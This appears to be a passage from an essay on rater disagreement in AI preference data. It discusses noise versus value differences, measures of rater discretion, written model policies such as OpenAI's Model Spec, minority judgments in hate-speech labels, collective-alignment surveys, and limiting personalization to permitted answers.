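- **Manifest content** is directly observable, such as the number of words in a document. Disagreement is noise, and the developer should remove it.
- **Latent pattern content** can be defined well in guidelines, but some items are ambiguous, such as an image that could show two different things. Some disagreement is reasonable.
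- **Latent projective content** requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience, for example to decide whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement is signal, and the developer should keep it.

They add that even the most subjective tasks contain some noise, so developers should still run pilot studies, train raters and keep sessions short.

The range helps a developer decide what to expect from raters, but a single preference pair can fall in several places on it. One answer may exceed a word limit, misread an ambiguous question and include a joke that some people find offensive. The range also doesn't show which differences a model should act on. A company that moderates posts needs one standard for sexist remarks, however much its raters' beliefs differ, and Röttger and colleagues would advise the company to write that standard down.

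### How much discretion raters have

Written principles often fail to decide a case. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the room this leaves to raters "discretion" and propose a way to measure it. For each preference pair, they check which answer each principle favours. There are three possible results:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
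- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either.

In an example from Buyl and colleagues, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful answer, but "See a doctor" does better on referring people to experts. Two raters who choose differently may both be applying the principles correctly but ranking them differently. To describe such rankings, Buyl and colleagues count how often a rater sides with one principle when it conflicts with another. If she sides with caution over helpfulness in 75% of conflicts, the gap between the two principles' weights is 1.10, the same as the score gap for an answer that wins 75% of the votes. Another rater might have a gap of −1.10. The two raters would then differ in their values, and the developer could see which ones.

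Buyl and colleagues tested Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF against 21 principles from a project that gathered public input. GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on roughly 15% to 20% of pairs. When there was a consensus, human annotators chose against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, choices the researchers call arbitrary.

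"Arbitrary" seems too strong. The study compares the raters' choices with the consensus of 21 principles that nobody had asked them to apply. That consensus may consist of one principle that favours an answer and 20 that favour neither. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. When it acted as a rater, it opposed the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that mainly shows that its choices match its own judgments.

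The classification could still help with lasting disagreements. If a rater has read the principles and keeps choosing against them where they agree, she is probably misapplying them or rejects one of them, and the developer can ask her which. If she keeps taking the same side where the principles conflict, she is using discretion that they allow.

### The case for a written policy

Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also weigh principles against each other. But legal precedents develop slowly, case by case, which leaves time to review and correct them. A rater usually records no reasons for her choice, and a deployed model can repeat it in millions of conversations.

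This is an argument for making the main trade-offs openly and in advance. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it as a document that outsiders can read, criticize and help improve, and that the company can revise as it learns from experience. Nobody could read, criticize or revise the preferences of a few hundred contractors in this way. A written policy also makes it more likely that two people who make the same request get the same treatment.

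Rules can also address harms that can't be seen in any single pair of answers. A message urging one voter to support a candidate may look harmless, but a model that writes a different message for each of a million voters could affect an election. A rater comparing two answers has no reason to think about that effect.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose and interpret the policy. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, according to a leak that Röttger and colleagues cite, and even rules that long leave gaps. If the policy is wrong, well-trained raters will apply the mistake consistently. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) note that it's unclear how to choose such principles fairly with broad public input, and they propose a method that starts from people's reasons and values.

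Even with everyone's input, the result can depend on how their judgments are combined. Suppose a policy says that a model should decline a request for a political message if the message would be both misleading and aimed at a vulnerable group. Three people consider a request. Ana thinks both conditions hold, Ben thinks only that the message is misleading, and Chloe thinks only that it targets a vulnerable group. Two of the three think each condition holds, so if they vote on each condition separately, the model declines. But Ben and Chloe would both let it answer, so if all three vote on the outcome, the model complies. A developer therefore has to decide whether to combine people's reasons or their verdicts.

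### The case for representing minority judgments

A policy based on majority opinion can leave the same people on the losing side every time. Suppose the same 70% of users disagree with the other 30% on ten questions of value. The larger group wins all ten majority votes. A proportional rule would let the smaller group decide roughly three of the questions, ideally the ones it cares about most. Social choice theory, which studies ways of combining many people's preferences into one decision, offers many such rules. Buyl and colleagues mention a recent push to use it in AI alignment.

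Proportionality is attractive for questions of taste and value but makes little sense for questions of fact. If 30% of people believe that antibiotics cure colds, a model shouldn't say so in 30% of its answers.

A minority may also know something the majority doesn't. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, cite the argument, made in earlier work, that a majority vote can be systematically wrong when few raters belong to the group that a statement targets. Their own study uses HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Raters disagreed about 950 posts in the test set, and for 405 of these (42.6%) they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

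When two raters labeled one of these 405 posts differently, their highlighted words overlapped by at least half in 58% of cases. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the raters had mostly read the same content but applied different standards. This is some evidence against careless reading, although the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate different standards from noise with three raters per post.

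The finding doesn't show who draws the line correctly, or that a model should represent both views. A developer who prefers written policies could reply that the raters needed a better definition of hate speech, which raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest using a graded scale of harm instead, and recruiting raters from the communities the posts target. They add that these raters should get proper pay, clear warnings and mental-health support, because reading abuse about one's own community can be distressing.

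### How OpenAI used public disagreement

OpenAI has tried to combine a written policy with public input. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranking four answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's written policy, the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could compare the policy with what the participants wanted.

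On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Disagreement about pseudoscience is hard to classify, because some participants may have believed the claims, while others may have thought an assistant shouldn't lecture people.

A researcher and an automated system separately turned the largest gaps into proposed changes. OpenAI sorted these into clarifications, where participants wanted what the policy already intended, and changes of principle. It adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, lists a reworded rule on political content among the changes. It also reports that OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content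 tailored to particular audiences.

OpenAI's own account fits this. It says participants had judged single answers and hadn't considered mass political persuasion or weighed erotica against children's safety. These are good reasons not to treat a survey as a binding vote, but they also left the final decision with the company, which says that changes to its highest-level rules are the least likely to be adopted. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

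The project also did little to settle disagreements among participants, because it focused on preferences most of them shared. The 80% average could hide a dissatisfied minority. If 90% of participants agreed with the policy 85% of the time and the other 10% agreed only 35% of the time, the average would still be 80%. Wu and Bodhwani similarly point out that a model can match a population's average exactly while getting every subgroup wrong.

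The CoVal dataset, which OpenAI released in January 2026, preserves more of the disagreement. Its participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some contradictory, and a shorter version keeps up to four that are popular and compatible. One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On balance, participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection and also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. Neither criterion is in the short version, which Hitzig and colleagues say often reflects participants' dominant views.

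The full version can hide disagreement too, once a developer turns it into a score. Each criterion counts in proportion to

$$\bar r \times n^{1/4}$$

where $\bar r$ is its average rating and $n$ is the number of people who rated it. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, it counts for nothing, just like one that nobody cares about. A criterion that a participant added has only one rating, because nobody else saw it, so it counts half as much as one that 16 people rated equally highly.

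The full and short versions predicted the crowd's combined ranking of new answers about equally well, putting 75% and 76% of pairs in the right order, respectively. The discarded criteria may still matter, because a combined ranking averages out most of what a minority wanted.

### Limits before tailoring

The objection to avoiding these disputes through personalization, by giving everyone the answer they want, is that some people want false or harmful answers. A model that had learned to satisfy every lasting preference would tell people that antibiotics will cure their cold if they wanted to hear it, and would help the manager discriminate.

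The usual reply is that a developer can set limits first and personalize within them. If $A(x)$ is the set of answers that the policy allows for prompt $x$, and $s(y,u)$ is how well answer $y$ suits user $u$, the model should give

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in A(x)} s(y,u)$$

A user's wishes then affect only which of the permitted answers she gets. Someone who believes in antibiotics could get a short or detailed explanation, in a warm or matter-of-fact tone, but not the false claim. Balepur and colleagues applied this kind of limit when they excluded unsafe answers before inferring personas.

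OpenAI's rules for companies that build on its models work similarly. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, these companies can change a model's style, set content preferences or give it a specialized role, but they can't present it as neutral while it secretly pushes an agenda. The Model Spec also forbids steering users by leaving out important perspectives. A personalized model could mislead someone this way without saying anything false, by giving her only the facts that support what she already thinks.

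Limits settle clear cases well, but they turn harder disputes into disputes about what belongs in $A(x)$. They can also harm the people that personalization should help. Röttger and colleagues cite research finding that non-Black raters were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A developer who learned the limits from such ratings might block ordinary speech before any personalization began. Some harm labels also flipped when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered their raters, which suggests that the choice of raters matters here.

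Developers could reduce this problem by collecting the two kinds of judgment separately. Raters for PKU-SafeRLHF already do something similar when they judge which answer is more helpful and which is safer. A developer could go further and ask raters whether either answer breaks a specific written rule, and then which answer they would rather receive. People from the groups most affected could review the rule and the cases where raters disagree about whether an answer breaks it. A rater who would rather receive the instructions for forging adoption papers could then say so without her label teaching the model to provide them.
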